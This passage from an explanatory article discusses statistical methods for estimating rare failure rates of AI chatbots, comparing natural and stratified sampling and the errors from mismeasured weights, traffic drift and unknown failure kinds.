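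Natural sampling can also miss rare failures, which is the weakness stratified tests were meant to fix. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. If the sample contains no such failure, the rate could still be as high as three per million under the 3/n rule, or 3,000 failures in a billion conversations. For these failures, Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling, which includes more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then corrects for the resulting bias.

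### What the weights require

That correction requires the share of cases in each stratum. A formula gives the exact shares for greatest common divisors, but someone has to measure them for conversations and traffic, and any mistake carries over into the estimated failure rate. In the invented example, if the rare stratum made up 0.3% of cases instead of 0.1%, the failure rate would be 0.07% instead of 0.03%. The standard error of 0.00014 does not include such a mistake, and testing more cases in each stratum would not reveal it.

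The shares also change over time. In the GPT-5.4 system card, OpenAI warns that its estimates from recent traffic describe a particular point in time. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, though changes to OpenAI's instructions to its models may explain part of this.

Outside researchers usually have no access to current traffic. Williams and colleagues repeated their test with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. Old public data can therefore give a rough idea of the rates, at least for this company's chatbot.

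The strata also have to cover every kind of case, but as the chest X-rays showed, there may be some kinds that nobody knows about. Suppose the system in the invented example also fails on every case of a kind the tester hasn't thought of, and these make up 0.05% of all cases. The estimate from a stratified test without them would still be about 0.03%, when the true failure rate is nearly 0.08%. A natural sample of 10,000 cases would include about five of them, and all five would count as failures.

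A tester can use both kinds of sample. To find out how common a stratum is, the tester has to sort inputs but not judge the system's answers, which often takes more work. Sorting a million natural inputs would measure a share of 0.1% to within about 3% of its value, whereas sorting 10,000 would measure it only to within about 32%. The tester can then closely examine a few hundred cases from each rare stratum and check a random sample of the rest for failures that fit none of the strata.
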